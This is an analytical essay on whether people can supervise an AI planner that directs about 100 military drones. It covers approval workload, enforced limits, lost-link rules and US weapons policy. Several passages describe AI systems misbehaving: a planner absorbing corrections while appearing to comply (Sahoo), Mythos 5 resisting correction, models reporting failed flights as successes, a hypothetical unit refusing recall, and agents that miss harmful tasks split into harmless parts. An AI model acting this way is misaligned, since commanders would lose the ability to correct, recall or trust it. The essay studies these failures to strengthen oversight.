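If she approves ten plans an hour, she has six minutes for each, but each plan covers 120 task changes, so she still has only three seconds per change. She can skip the routine changes and study the worrying ones, if she can tell which those are. The plan also goes out of date as she reads, because each drone is due for a new task after five minutes. In practice she would have to approve a general scheme, such as where the armed drones wait and what they may attack, and let the planner fill in the tasks.

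The army could add people. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, 1,200 checks an hour would keep ten people busy full time. That is far fewer than 100 pilots, but each checker would see only a tenth of the plan, so they might all miss a stretch of road that no drone was watching.

Approving only the strikes cuts the number of decisions, though the commander can still fall behind. Suppose each check takes her two minutes and requests arrive at random. Her average delay before starting on a request is

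$$W = \frac{s\rho}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where s is the length of a check and ρ is the share of her time that checks take up. The last column of the table shows how far a truck travels at 40 kilometres an hour during the delay and the check together.

| Strike requests an hour | Share of her time | Average delay | Distance the truck travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1 minute | 2.0 km |
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes | 2.7 km |
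| 27 | 90% | 9 minutes | 7.3 km |

Adding seven requests an hour makes the delay more than four times as long. Real delays would probably be longer still, because trucks tend to arrive in convoys, so the requests would come in clusters. A commander facing these delays will be tempted to shorten the checks.

If the supervisor only watches, no decisions wait for her approval, because the planner acts unless she stops it. But she has to notice a mistake in time, and the planner supplies the information on her display. A review afterwards gives her as much time as she wants and can keep the planner from repeating a mistake, but it can't undo an attack. The review may also be wrong. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that a force may infer the effects of an attack from the same data systems that informed the decision to attack. Reviewers would need another source, such as a patrol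 that visits the site.

### Davidovic's case against relying on human judgment

Davidovic argues that four features that make language-model agents useful in war also move judgment from people to the agent. Giving people more time would not solve this problem.

| Feature | What the army gains | What the agent now decides |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | It sends another drone for a better view without asking | When the evidence is good enough, and when to consult a person |
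| Interpretation | It makes sense of video, radio intercepts and patrol reports that disagree | What the reports, and its own rules, mean |
| Goal-directedness | It splits an aim into sub-goals and reorders them as things change | What the commander's intent amounts to in practice |
| Dynamic memory | It recalls that tree shade altered a vehicle's colour last time | The background against which it judges the next case |

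Davidovic describes the loss as a loss of two kinds of authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally. Epistemic authority is the right and duty to form the beliefs behind those choices. A planner that decides which sightings to trust and what counts as reinforcing the town has taken over much of both.

People want human judgment in the kill chain for different reasons. Some expect it to make weapons safer, some want somebody to be responsible, and others think that human dignity or stable institutions require it. Davidovic proposes that, whatever the reason, human judgment must at least be a key part of the ordinary explanation of why an attack happened. If the explanation for why a drone hit one truck and not another is mostly about how an agent combined sensor reports, the human's approval does not meet this minimum.

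One of the three objections she considers is that people already exercised their judgment when they built and tested the agent. She agrees that people needn't decide every step, but thinks the distance between their judgment and the result can become too great. Once the agent has set its own sub-goals and revised them based on its memory, neither the developer's intent nor the commander's explains much about the result.

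Another objection is that people can oversee the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously but doubts that anyone could do it without another AI tool. She also points out that the people watching that tool would be asking whether the agent was performing as expected, and nobody would be asking whether to attack the truck. She leaves open whether such layered oversight could be enough.

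The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. One reply is that the planner could mislead that person by leaving out facts. In the same way, a police officer might tell a prosecutor that the accused was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but not mention a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the officer's omission explains the mistake.

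Davidovic then weighs two ways forward. She considers banning language-model agents from combining battlefield data and managing battles, and rejects a ban as unrealistic because armies and industry already use such agents in some form. Her alternative is to change what people expect of human judgment, in four steps:

- Stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard in places where it can't have any effect. There it is "window dressing" that draws attention away from other measures.
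- Develop new ways to test agents, including attacks by red teams and trials of people and machines working together.
- Require strong oversight mechanisms, including guardrails that no language model interprets.
- Set limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, depending on why people wanted it in the first place.

Her claim covers only some uses of agents. She accepts that human judgment can reduce other risks, such as mistakes by the object-recognition software that picks targets for one-way attack drones. This distinction fits the division between simple drones and a capable planner quite well, since people can check a drone's work much more easily than the planner's.

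Suppose the planner shows the commander one image and the words "army supply truck", but another drone has filmed children in the back of the truck. She could study the image for an hour without learning about the children, so her approval would not protect them, however careful and sincere it was.

But Davidovic is too quick to conclude that human judgment no longer matters when an agent selects the evidence. If no drone attacks near the school because the commander drew a zone around it, her judgment is one explanation for that, even if there are others. Human staffs have also always filtered what commanders see. Davidovic could reply that a staff officer, unlike the agent, can answer for the filtering. That is a good point about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the agent filters worse.

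An army could partly measure how much judgment the planner takes away from commanders. For a random sample of strike requests, it could give the commander only the planner's summary and a second officer all the raw reports. If the two disagreed no more often than two officers given identical material, the planner's filtering would be doing little harm. Davidovic offers no such measurement.

Her reply about real-time oversight is also too sweeping. Software can compare a target's coordinates with a no-attack zone without interpreting anything, and she recommends such guardrails in her own third step. The fact that armies already use agents also doesn't show that a ban would fail, since armies were using landmines when most states banned them.

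### Corrections that change nothing

All this assumes that the planner changes course when the commander tells it to. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, argues that a planner may accept a correction and carry on much as before. An agent that replans can fit the new instruction into its existing strategy. Sahoo calls this correction absorption.

Sahoo describes an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing and an enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target. The commander orders the drones to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target area. At the bridge, the commander might tell the planner to stop treating covered trucks as military. The planner could agree, relabel them "suspected supply vehicles", give them the same value as before, and send the same drones after them.

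An acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that a correction worked. Sahoo would divide the change in behaviour by the change the commander intended, so a fully effective correction scores 1 and one absorbed without changing behaviour scores close to 0. This requires the commander to say in advance what should change, for example that strike requests for covered trucks should fall to zero. That is easy for a clear prohibition but hard for an instruction such as "be more careful near the farms".

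Sahoo also suggests occasionally testing the planner with small, inconsequential corrections that look like routine orders. This would catch a planner that ignored every correction. It might miss one that accepted minor corrections and resisted only those that interfered with its goal, as Mythos 5 did when it kept attacking the software project despite being told that its target was real. The river mission is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often real planners absorb corrections.

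### How well people supervise machines

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. They build on what Bainbridge, in 1983, called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves her less prepared to step in when she is needed. People who have to approve one request after another also stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

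AI planners add a danger that older machines didn't have. If developers train an agent on whether people approve its plans, approvals from tired reviewers can teach it to write confident plans that are easy to skim. A planner could learn this from the staff who review its plans without anyone intending it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a review that argues for a position, and some of its evidence on fading skills comes from self-reports and early studies. The evidence that people miss faults in an agent's work is more direct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

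The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. Still, each task involved only a single function in a familiar programming language, so six minutes looks very short for reviewing a plan with 120 task changes.

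An obvious failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. A commander's staff may not stay alert for even an hour after the planner visibly fails.

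Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An army should probably choose supervisors who have planned operations over people who are only used to the software. It also shouldn't judge their attention by counting clicks, because when participants fixed a fault, they had spent more of the task not typing than when they didn't.

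People who must approve each of an agent's actions can still let many harmful ones through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved actions as the agent worked let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were shown, or 40%. Another group wrote rules for the agent beforehand and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached them as requests. Among the first 94 participants, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group without rules, although only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

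This may be because people who write rules assume the rules have already caught anything dangerous. A commander who draws a no-attack zone at 05:30 might read strike requests less carefully at 08:00. She should still draw the zone, particularly if software enforces it, but adding one safeguard can make others less effective.

### Are soldiers better at it?

Military training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Usually, a human analyst or an AI system then gave advice, some of which was wrong, and the person could change their answer.

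In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Adjusted to count only trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. This is encouraging because it suggests that officers would pay attention to a planner's test results.

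Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to switch. But rejecting good advice can be deadly. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

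The experiment consisted of ten quick decisions that put nobody in danger, and the civilians took part three years before the cadets. It couldn't show how people perform in the fifth hour of a shift. It also couldn't measure failures to act when the software raises no alarm, which may be the more likely mistake for a commander who is only watching.

The design of the screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If the commander can approve a strike with one key but has to fill in a form to refuse it, people will probably die in strikes that the commander should have refused.

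### One person and a hundred machines

The best evidence that one person can supervise a large group of machines comes from a field exercise that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes from the exercise that a single person can. Two commanders took turns directing mixed groups of ground robots and drones, some real and some simulated, through a mock town while sensors tracked signs of strain such as heart rate. Only 3.2% of 12,181 workload estimates were in the overload range.

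Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commanders to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments. They didn't steer each machine, so their role was much like approving a general plan and leaving the tasks to software. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017, and other team members changed batteries and watched for safety problems. The headset prevented the researchers from measuring visual workload, so they estimated it with a model.

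Identifying targets was the easiest part of the exercise, because printed tags that the robots' cameras could read stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. Nobody had to decide whether a truck was military, for example. The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct 100 machines, but it hardly tested whether that person can judge what to attack. Lacey writes that one person could "control" 110 drones 97% of the time. He seems to mean this exercise, in which 97% of workload estimates were below the overload threshold.

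Even simple monitoring gets harder when the number of drones changes sharply. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Changes of two or four drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but jumps of eight or more reduced it. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring, leaving people the harder work of assigning tasks and handling new problems.

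Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for tired supervisors, including breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. Two others would suit strike approvals. The officer could record her own view of the vehicle before seeing the planner's, or the army could plant known errors among the requests to see whether she catches them. The army would need to take great care that wrongly approving a fake request can't launch a real attack.

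Recording a view first takes time. If it adds 30 seconds to each two-minute check, the average delay at 20 requests an hour rises from two minutes to more than six. An army that wanted careful approvals would need a second officer to share the work, or a planner that made fewer requests.

### Will the side with human supervisors lose?

Some military writers think trying to supervise the planner is a mistake. Lacey expects any force with human supervisors to lose. He imagines a war in which millions of AI agents fight over networks and satellites while thousands of swarms attack at once. The agents shift drones between targets and rewrite their own methods during the battle. No human could follow this, so he would have people state everything they want in the commander's intent beforehand.

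Hill and Gerras, who teach at the U.S. Army War College, reach a similar conclusion from psychology in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women can't keep up with a conveyor belt and start hiding the chocolates they were supposed to wrap. Hill and Gerras expect officers with too many decisions to improvise in similar ways. The officers may bundle many small decisions into one approval, accept whatever the AI recommends, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. The machine would then be in control, even though the army still said a human was in the loop.

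Approving ten plans an hour would be this kind of bundling, done as official policy. As an example of deference, Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each person and felt like "a stamp of approval". But Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' policy was more to blame than the machine's speed.

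The argument from speed is most convincing when it is applied narrowly. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* applies it only to decisions in which the difference in speed between attack and defence settles the outcome, and accepts that people add value in planning, intelligence and most other work. Lacey applies it more broadly, to the decisive early battles as a whole.

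His own figures suggest that even a very intense campaign can leave people time to supervise. He credits AI with helping the United States plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days during the 2026 war against Iran, or about one every four minutes across the whole force. If 20 teams had shared the work evenly, each would have had well over an hour per strike. Teams would have had less time in the busiest periods, and the average doesn't show that anyone used the time well. But Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in that war.

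A faster force can also make mistakes faster. White, in an essay for the War College's online journal, warns that automated decisions invite deception and runaway crises, and wants commanders to set restraints before the fighting starts. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees with Lacey that on-the-loop supervision tends to become rubber-stamping under real conditions, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that an enemy who knows a force relies on autonomy can poison its data or manipulate its behaviour, so removing the human would make the force a better target.

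Lacey would leave the decision to start a war to people, and he concedes that the AI might collapse when it meets something outside its training. He also expects it to pursue the commander's intent without moral considerations unless staff officers have written them into it. That intent might run to tens of thousands of pages. At two minutes a page, one officer would need about 17 working weeks to read 20,000 of them, and would still not know how the AI would interpret them. Lacey would therefore still need people to supervise the planner, but they would have to do it all in advance.

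People's choices also affect how quickly a decision must be made. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* argues that designers should treat the human role as a core principle, and rejects the idea that this kind of war is inevitable. INSS's *Losing the Loop* argues that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply when a system has more autonomy. At the bridge, the army can give the commander more time by placing camera drones farther away. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to arrive if it is first seen four kilometres away, which is enough for a two-minute check if no other checks are waiting. An attack drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers the same distance in 72 seconds.

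The army could therefore let the planner shoot down incoming drones by itself but require human approval for every attack on a vehicle. This distinction is hard to maintain when approval requests fill the commander's screen. An overloaded commander could clear them by changing a setting so that approaching trucks also count as incoming threats.

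## Which limits can be enforced outside the planner?

An overloaded commander may change a setting she shouldn't, and a planner may misread its orders. A limit in separate software holds in both cases, as long as neither can alter it during the operation. Engineers can store such limits on the drones, or in a program that checks every message from the planner before it reaches the drones.

In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had 21 language models fly simulated drones and six fly real quadcopters, while conventional software checked every command before it reached the aircraft. Limits that the models couldn't access held in every trial, but a safeguard that passed through the model failed in at least one.

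The result is encouraging but narrow. The real flights were low and inside netted cages, and the researchers wrote all the tests themselves. They also found and fixed faults in the checking software, including one that could have hidden that a drone had left its permitted area. Because the checks ran on the ground, they didn't cover commands that reached a drone by another route. Limits stored on the drone would cover those commands too, so an army would probably want both ground checks and onboard limits.

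### Permitted commands

The simplest limit is a fixed list of commands. Drone 37's list might include flying to a point, circling, filming and returning, and its software would reject anything else. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that an unmanned system carry out a command only if it comes from the authorised controller and the system's current mode allows it. The system should report any other command and fall back on a preset action. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for swarms, in which a language model turns an operator's sentence into a validated sequence of commands from a fixed set.

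A list like this stops the planner from using a command it has invented or copied wrongly from a manual. Enemy text that persuades the planner also can't change which commands the list allows. In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, the check added a median of 0.12 milliseconds, while the models typically needed 0.6 to 3.1 seconds for each step. The software refused at least one command in 27 of the routine simulated flights, and the models still completed 22 of those flights.

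A list of permitted actions makes the planner less flexible. If nobody thought to include playing a recorded message, the planner can't use a drone's loudspeaker to warn refugees off the road. And an armed drone's list has to include attacking, so the list alone can't keep the drone from attacking the wrong truck.

### Area, time and orders that expire

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off or get further input from an operator. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) points out that the 2012 version limited only time. He reads the new wording as ruling out autonomous weapons with no bounds on where and when they operate.

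At the bridge, the staff could load three limits into every drone: a box around the approach roads, the hours from 06:00 to noon, and the no-attack zone around the school. If the planner confused this bridge with another, it could still send drones to the wrong place, but they wouldn't attack there. Wiping the planner's memory at 09:10 wouldn't erase the zone either. But when the commander extended the zone to the hall at 09:00, the staff would have had to update every drone in the air and every replacement on the ground.

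An enemy who works out where the box ends can unload his trucks just outside it. The planner may also find a way around a limit. It could wait to attack a truck until it is one metre outside the school zone, where the explosion could still reach the playground. The zone therefore needs a margin for the blast and for navigation errors. An error of 300 metres in a drone's position shifts its no-attack zone by the same distance. The drone study's results assume correct position data, which an army can't count on when the enemy is interfering with satellite navigation.

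A task order can also carry its own expiry time, which stops a drone from acting on outdated information about the road. If an attack order lasts 90 seconds, an armed drone that needs 72 seconds to reach its truck has 18 seconds to spare. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel one kilometre in those 90 seconds. If the order lasted ten minutes, the truck could be almost seven kilometres away, and the drone would have far more vehicles to mistake for it.

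Orders that expire quickly need frequent renewal. Renewing orders for 100 drones every minute takes 6,000 messages an hour, compared with 1,200 if each order lasts five minutes, and every transmission helps the enemy find the sender. Conventional software should time the orders, because language models are bad at keeping time. Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to keep a drone in the air for about ten seconds, and the models were within two seconds of the target in only 26 of 110 simulated flights. A model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another request.

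### A separate release for the weapon

An order may give the right place and time but name the wrong truck. One safeguard is to let the planner move an armed drone into position but require a separate message before the drone can attack. Wei and Shu (2026) argue for this on principle in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. In their design, a model's output can't directly trigger the use of force, and the state controls the constraints and final approval, not the company that supplies the model.

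The Department of Defense safety guide recommends at least two messages, one to arm the weapon and one to fire, each produced by a separate action of the controller. That prevents an accidental key press or a garbled signal from firing a weapon. But the guide's definition of a controller includes software, and it lets software consent to a shot if an operator has set or checked the criteria beforehand. If the planner sends both messages, requiring two offers little protection when it has chosen the wrong target. The guide also advises against giving AI control of firing functions, so it is unclear how much of this it would allow a planner to do.

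BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) opens with a team of drones that finds a target, picks a route and a weapon, and then stops so that a person can decide. Whether that limit is enforced outside the planner depends on which software does the stopping. A planner that stops only because its instructions tell it to won't stop if it misreads them. If the drone can't fire without a code that only the commander's own device can produce, the planner can't make it fire by misreading its instructions. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a confirmation step that the model can't access at all, such as a physical button for the operator, but they haven't built one.

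A release should also cover only one vehicle. Suppose the commander approves an attack on a truck, which then disappears behind a barn. The truck that comes out on the other side may be a different one. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Burak Oktenli proposes tying each authorisation to the evidence that justified it. If the drone loses track of the truck, the approval lapses and the commander has to look again.

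Requiring a separate release gives a commander another decision when she may already have too many, and it depends on a working link at the moment of attack. It also can't correct errors or omissions in what the planner shows her.

### A last look by the drone

An armed drone can compare what its camera sees with the description in its task order and cancel the attack if they don't match. This could save the army ambulance at 08:15 if the planner had labelled it a supply truck. The check should only be able to cancel an attack. A drone that could also pick a better target would no longer be simple, and it would go against the guide's recommendation that autonomous functions attack only targets an authorised person has defined in advance.

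Checks of this kind also cancel some attacks that should go ahead. Suppose the planner orders 100 attacks, five of them on civilian vehicles. If the drones recognise four of those five but also wrongly reject a tenth of the military vehicles, they cut wrongful attacks from five to one but also cancel nine or ten lawful ones. Many commanders would accept that near a school, but they might not if the drones were protecting their own soldiers from an armoured attack.

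The figures get worse if the planner's mistake came from the drones. If a camera drone mistook the ambulance for a truck, an armed drone with the same software will probably make the same mistake, which is called a common-cause failure. The armed drone might then catch only one of the five. Using software from another maker, or adding a heat sensor to the camera, would make the last look more independent but the drone heavier and more expensive.

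### When a drone loses contact

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control that designers build in before an attack from a person's power to stop one in progress. When a drone loses its link, only the built-in control remains. Its designers have to decide in advance whether it should then continue, wait, return, or abort the mission and make itself safe.

| Default | Reasonable case | Dangerous case |
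|---|---|---|
| Continue | A camera drone is watching an empty road | An armed drone is about to attack, and the commander has called off the attack |
| Wait | The link fails for a few seconds | The battery runs out above a column of refugees |
| Return | An unarmed drone has plenty of battery left | An armed drone lands beside its crew, or shows the enemy where they are |
| Abort | The drone is over an empty field | The explosive charge comes down near the school, or an interceptor lets a bomb through |

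A drone's response to losing contact may need to depend on its load. After 45 seconds without contact, software on a DroneUp delivery drone checks whether the delivery winch is locked. The drone flies home if it is, and otherwise first allows 30 more seconds for the delivery to finish. The load matters more when it is explosive. The Department of Defense guide recommends a preset safe state for lost links and lists a drone that "returns armed" among the possible accidents. It also recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points, so an armed drone could land away from people.

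Continuing a task after a lost connection is technically easy. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated flights, a script with no language model started a survey and then lost its connection for four minutes. The server held the flight plan, so the drone still completed all 19 items, in about 38 minutes. An operator running a survey wants this behavior.

It is much less desirable at the bridge. At 10:17 the planner orders an armed drone to attack a truck parked in the school zone as soon as the truck leaves. At 10:18 the drone loses contact. At 10:20 the commander agrees to a truce to let both sides collect their wounded, and withdraws her order. At 10:21 the truck drives out to help, and the drone, still out of contact, has the planner's order to attack it.

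A drone that continues will attack it if the order is still valid. A five-minute order remains valid until 10:22, while a 90-second order would have expired before the truce began. The other defaults are also risky. If the drone waits, it may run out of power over the stretcher teams. If it flies home, it carries a live charge over them, and if it lands where it is, they may walk into it. The best rule here is probably for the drone to give up permission to attack as soon as contact fails, circle briefly in case contact returns, and then fly to an empty recovery point while the battery lasts.

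The commander still doesn't know which rule the drone followed. The safety guide recommends treating an unmanned system as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe, so she should hold back the stretcher teams until the drone turns up or its order has expired. She shouldn't rely on the planner to tell her that every drone has stopped. In the drone study, 124 flights failed, and the models reported 62 of them as successes. In 23 of those 62, a true message looked like completion, usually confirmation that the drone had accepted a movement command. A planner could easily make the same mistake with a message that a drone had accepted a recall. If the truck explodes, it may be hard to find out why, because weapons that operate with little or no data link may leave little evidence (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

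Contact may also return only briefly. Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly. If one clear signal restored permission to attack, an enemy jamming the link could influence when the weapon fires by pausing the jamming. The drone at the bridge should therefore discard the 10:17 order and wait for a new one, even if its link recovers at 10:21.

This gives the enemy a reason to jam everything, since drones that can't attack are no threat to its trucks. Oktenli replies that a drone that loses general permission to attack can still navigate, film, follow a truck or relay messages, and that it could still be allowed to attack some classes of target if several onboard sensors agree. That makes jamming less rewarding, but some trucks would still get through. Wei and Shu see a similar trade-off in systems that shut down whenever their AI model is unavailable.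 Shutting down may be safer than carrying on, but it makes these systems brittle if they have no fallback.

The Department of Defense directive leaves room for different rules on whether a weapon may continue without a communications link. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but says that minimising failure doesn't mean never attacking. An interceptor that protects a barracks from incoming drones might reasonably continue without a link, but an armed drone near a school should not.

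### A simple drone can't check the reason

All these limits concern facts a drone can measure or recognise, such as its position, the time and the shape of a truck. Checking them reveals very little about why the planner targeted the truck.

Suppose the planner decides that cutting off all food to the town is the quickest way to weaken the garrison. One task order closes the eastern road to trucks, another closes the northern road, and a third stops the ferry. Each order has a plausible military purpose and stays within its area and hours. Together they starve the civilians, which the law of war forbids as a method of warfare. None of the drones can detect this, because each has only its own order. The planner may not detect it either, if its sub-goals mention the garrison and nobody told it how many other people live there.

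Language-model agents have a related weakness. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that agents which usually refused a harmful task when given it whole were much less likely to refuse when they received it as separate, harmless-looking parts. Making each drone more intelligent would therefore not be enough if each one still saw only a fragment of the plan.

Regulation can miss the same problem. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarises CSIS's criticism that US policy focuses on the munition and overlooks the software that assigns its targets. An army could test all 100 drones at the bridge, find that each always obeys its limits, and still not know whether the planner's orders, taken together, are lawful.

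A separate program that checks every task order could catch some of these cases. It could block an order to close the last open road into the town, or require a person's approval before a third attack on food trucks in one day. Such rules work without a language model, but somebody has to think of them first. The army needs a person or another capable AI to read the whole plan and judge its purpose in order to catch a harmful combination that nobody foresaw.

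Supporters of layered checks can accept all this and still argue that the checks reduce harm. Suppose a planner issues 100 harmful orders. If the limits on area and time stop 40, the drones' last look stops 30 of the remaining 60, and the commander refuses 10 of the 30 that reach her, 20 get through instead of 100. Those 20 would be the orders that appear acceptable by every check's criteria, so another check of the same sort would probably stop few of them. The limits on area and time also cap the damage from a bad plan that no check detects. A planner restricted to one bridge until noon can do terrible harm there, but it can't besiege the next town or continue past noon.

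### What smarter drones would change

A more capable drone could check more of the reason behind an order. Under the definition in IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021), a fully autonomous weapon must be able to find and categorise lawful targets by itself and abort an attack if, for example, it would endanger civilians. Such a drone might detect the children in the back of the truck even when the task order describes only an army vehicle. If it were also given the commander's intent, it might detect that the truck was driving away from the town and query whether the attack still made sense.

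But the army would then have to test 100 systems that interpret her purpose instead of one, and an enemy who captured a drone might learn the aim of the operation as well as the stretch of road it was assigned.

Recall could become harder too. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes an autonomous unit ordered to "defend at all costs". When tensions ease, its commanders try to recall it, but it treats the recall as contrary to its objective and keeps operating. The scenario is invented, so it doesn't show how likely this failure is. A drone that follows a short list of commands has no objective to weigh against a recall, though it still needs to receive the message.

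Small models may also not be good enough yet. Ramos Silva and Burke ran three on a laptop, and each passed only one or two of eight simulated missions, most of them basic flying tasks. Giving the models fewer functions to choose from helped only one. The models had to issue flight commands, which is a different skill from recognising civilians, and some were already old. Still, an army would want much better results before trusting a model of that size to question a planner's orders.

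A compromise is to give the drone a more capable model but let that model only cancel attacks. Its errors could stop some lawful attacks, but they couldn't add a target or extend an order.

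## Where do law, policy and AI companies draw the line between planning and attacking?

Engineers can build all of these limits, but an army only has to install the ones that law or policy requires. Most existing rules apply to weapons, but in this design the planning software makes nearly all the judgements, and it may not count as part of a weapon.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this phrase was unchanged from the 2012 version and was a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up the old one's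 ambiguities. A fixed level would be hard to write, because an interceptor guarding a barracks needs less human judgement per shot than an armed drone near a school. But because the wording is vague, officials can approve a system in which people exercise very little judgement.

The directive's main check is a review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they must also verify that operators can understand the controls and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

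Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some operator-supervised defensive systems that attack objects rather than people. One exemption covers the defence of deployed drones. The planner at the bridge could therefore launch interceptors to protect its camera drones even if the three officials had never reviewed that function, although such a launch might start an accidental clash between two planners.

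The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

The 2023 text still appears to be in force at the end of 2026. In July, Just Security argued that the text's definitions still needed an update.

### Is the planner part of the weapon?

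The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The makers of a planner that runs on a server could argue that the directive doesn't cover it because it carries no explosives. This argument is sound if the software only advises, because a person reads the recommendation and selects the target, and the weapon that attacks it is semi-autonomous.

The argument is much weaker for a planner that sends task orders. Suppose the planner orders an armed drone to attack a particular truck without any person's approval. Considered alone, the drone doesn't fit the definition of semi-autonomous, because no person selected the truck, or the definition of autonomous, because it can't select a target.

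| What the planner does | The drone alone | Planner and drone together |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a truck, which the commander approves | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Orders an attack on one truck without approval | Fits neither definition | Autonomous |
| Orders an attack on any military vehicle until 07:00 | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Whether the planner counts matters only in the middle row. In the bottom row, the drone needs a senior review either way. A developer who wanted to avoid review would therefore have a reason to keep the drones simple and put target selection in the planner.

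The directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the Pentagon's general military dictionary, which includes the related equipment and personnel that a weapon needs for self-sufficiency. The drones' simplicity is therefore a reason to include the planner, because a drone at the bridge has nothing to attack until the planner names a vehicle. A Harpy, by contrast, can hunt for radars without a headquarters. A Pentagon lawyer could reply that a bomber also gets its targets from an operations centre, and nobody reviews the centre as part of the bomber. But the bomber's weapons stay semi-autonomous because people in that centre select the targets. If software selects them instead, the comparison doesn't support leaving the planner out.

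The better reading is that a planner is part of an autonomous weapon system if it selects targets and sends attack orders. But the armed services decide which systems to submit for review, and they may prefer to treat the planner as separate from the weapon. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a system needs review, but only when one of the services or another senior office asks.

The directive is stricter about systems that can switch modes. A system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the senior review, even if its commander always approves each strike. Developers therefore can't avoid the review by promising that the commander will leave off a setting that lets the planner's attacks go ahead without her. If the planner was cleared only as semi-autonomous, an overloaded commander who had technicians add such a setting would be breaking the directive.

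### The wording at the United Nations

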